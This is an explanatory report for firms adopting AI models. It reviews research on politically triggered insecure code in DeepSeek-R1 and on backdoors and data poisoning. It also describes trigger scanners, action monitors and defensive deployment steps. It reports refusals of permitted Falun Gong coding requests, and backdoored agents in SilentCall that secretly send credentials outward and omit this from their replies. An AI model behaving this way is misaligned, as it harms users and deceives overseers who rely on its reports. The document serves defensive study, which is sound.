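CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for some customers than for others. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

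When the instructions didn't describe what the code was for, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when they said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, against about 48 expected at the ordinary rate. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is closer to 43.

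The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Comparing 120 descriptions with a baseline at the usual 5 per cent significance level will produce about six significant differences by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. But it found significantly less secure code with mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and a pattern involving these particular subjects is unlikely to be due to chance. A language model graded the programs and was 91 per cent accurate on 85 that a person had also graded. Its mistakes would distort the comparison only if they were more common with some descriptions than with others.

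CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that training on the Chinese government's positions taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this had the side effect of making its code less secure.

Other political behaviour is more likely to be deliberate. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which gives developers a reason to train models this way. American models can be politically biased too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses R1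 alongside Grok, an American model.

CrowdStrike tested R1's parameters directly, so running the model locally would not remove the effect. A smaller model trained on R1's answers was often even more biased. However, R1 dates from January 2025, so someone would have to repeat the study to find out whether DeepSeek's current models behave the same way.

The pump maker's engineers write software for industrial plants and might mention a customer's location in a request. They can leave such details out when the task doesn't need them. But the 19 per cent baseline matters more to most firms than the political effect, because somebody has to check the code whoever the customer is.

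### Planting a behaviour in training

CrowdStrike's researchers could guess which words to try, but a developer or an outsider could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, a cue that nobody else knows. Researchers call this a backdoor. It is stored in the model's parameters, whereas the backdoors that intruders install are separate programs.

The risk that a model hides harmful behaviour became prominent with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to produce harmful text after cues such as a particular year, and the behaviour survived safety training.

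An attacker may need very few documents to plant a trigger in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

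Developers train models on text from the public web, so an outsider might be able to plant a trigger in a trusted company's model without the company's knowledge. But Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their trigger, which makes a model produce gibberish, survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than theft.

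In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) altered two small open-weight models so that an agent would work normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agent still did the requested task but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. It did this in at least 99.6 per cent of requests, and in the main test it never told the user. The larger altered model matched the original's average score on 18 standard benchmarks, so a firm choosing models by benchmark would have had no warning.

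In both studies, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The studies show that a hostile developer or an outsider could do the same, but they are not evidence that any company has.

### Why testing cannot prove that a trigger is absent

Suppose the pump maker gives an agent n randomly chosen tasks and it handles all of them safely. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the result, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, this is about 3/n.

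After 1,000 tests without a failure, the pump maker can be fairly confident that the agent fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. At 200 emails a day, the agent could still fail about three times every five days. The 0.3 per cent bound also applies only if real emails resemble the test emails, and an attacker will write emails that differ from them.

The bound is almost useless for hidden triggers. If the trigger is the year 2028 and the firm runs all its tests with the current date, it learns nothing about 2028 from a million safe results. The firm can test later dates, but it can't test every possible trigger. There are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take almost 4,000 years.

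Tests are more useful when the firm can guess what might trigger bad behaviour. It can test prompts that include its own name, its customers' countries and future dates. Detecting small effects takes many tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as CrowdStrike's Tibet result, a firm would need roughly 400 programs written with the suspected trigger in the prompt and 400 without it.

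### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Researchers have also looked for triggers in the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the scanner gets the model to reproduce text it memorised in training, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how the model reacts to them. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a closed hosted model.

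According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models planted with a fixed response to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion.

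Another method searches a model's parameters for signs of a backdoor trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested this on two small models and correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

A scanner may also identify the topic of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that responded to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would know which topic to look into but would not have proof of the hidden behaviour.

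Removing a planted behaviour is sometimes possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that specialised training reduced such behaviour in test models even when the researchers didn't know the trigger, though ordinary safety training is unreliable. A firm can't be certain the removal worked, for the same reason it can't prove a model never had a trigger.

### How to adopt a model safely

A firm can limit the damage from a hidden trigger even if it never finds the trigger. Measures that do this also help against hijacking and ordinary mistakes, so they are useful for models from any country.

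1. Verify the files. Download the model from the developer's own page, compare the checksum, prefer a format that stores only numbers, and read any extra scripts before running them. Keep a record of the exact version, because test results may not apply to the next one.
2. Isolate the model on a machine or cloud account without access to live systems, and use invented data for the first tests.
3. Deny outbound connections by default, as on other servers. This would stop an agent like the one in *SilentCall* from sending credentials to an unlisted address.
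4. Limit tools and credentials. Give each agent its own account with access only to what the current task needs.
5. Log every action where the agent can't alter the record. The agents in *SilentCall* left the theft out of their replies, so an agent's own summary is not evidence of what it did.
6. Compare outputs with a model from another developer, and have a person examine important differences. Two models may share a flaw if one learned from the other's answers.
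7. Keep a way to stop the agent. Someone should be able to disable its account and disconnect its machine at any hour, and staff should know how to do its work without it.

Software can also inspect each action before the agent carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor in which a small model flags dangerous commands and a larger one reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. It caught every attempted theft and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands, or about 17 a day for an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands daily. But every theft in the test used the same command, so that detection rate may not hold for thefts that use other commands.

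To guard against hijacking, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a firm should not give one agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to communicate outside the firm all at once. An agent that uses the pump maker's price lists to answer customers' emails needs all three. The firm could have the agent draft replies and an employee send them. But employees who approve hundreds of drafts may stop reading them, so it is better to require approval only for messages to new addresses, payments, deletions and changes to access.

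With a hosted model, the firm has no files to verify and can't block the connection to the provider, but it can still control the tools and accounts it gives the agent. The provider may change the model with little notice, so the firm should repeat its most important tests regularly.

Logs help only if someone acts on them, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. The pump maker could give its own agent a task that requires a forbidden action and check whether anyone notices.

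### Banning models by country or testing every supplier

Some governments and firms prefer to exclude models developed in certain countries. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said CAISI's results on DeepSeek showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The best argument for a ban is that tests can't rule out a hidden trigger, so a buyer has to consider who made the model and who could pressure them. A hostile government might order a developer to plant a trigger or hand over customers' data, and a foreign customer would have little legal recourse. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law already requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A ban is also simpler than testing, since few firms of 400 people could run 30,000 test requests.

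The measured weaknesses don't line up with the developer's country, which is the best argument for testing every supplier. DeepSeek's model was easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2, also Chinese, resisted every published attack CAISI tried. The contestants hijacked all 13 frontier models. A firm that banned Chinese models would still be exposed to faults in American ones and to triggers that outsiders plant in training data from the web.

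Bans are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can alter one and publish it under another name. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public repositories outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined. A firm that bans Chinese models may therefore still buy a product built on one. The ban could also deprive the firm of a useful tool in an emergency, as it would have deprived Hugging Face.

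A ban is easiest to justify for hosted services, because testing a model can't show what its provider does with the data. It is harder to justify for a downloaded model on an isolated machine, where the firm controls what the model can reach. For work where a single hidden failure could be disastrous, such as remote control of customers' plants, the pump maker could reasonably exclude any developer that a hostile government can compel. It should still test the remaining suppliers' models and limit their access.

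Small firms can rely on others for some of the testing. NIST says CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal agencies adopt it. If the results are public, the pump maker could use them after checking that the tests covered hijacking and the exact version of the model it plans to install.
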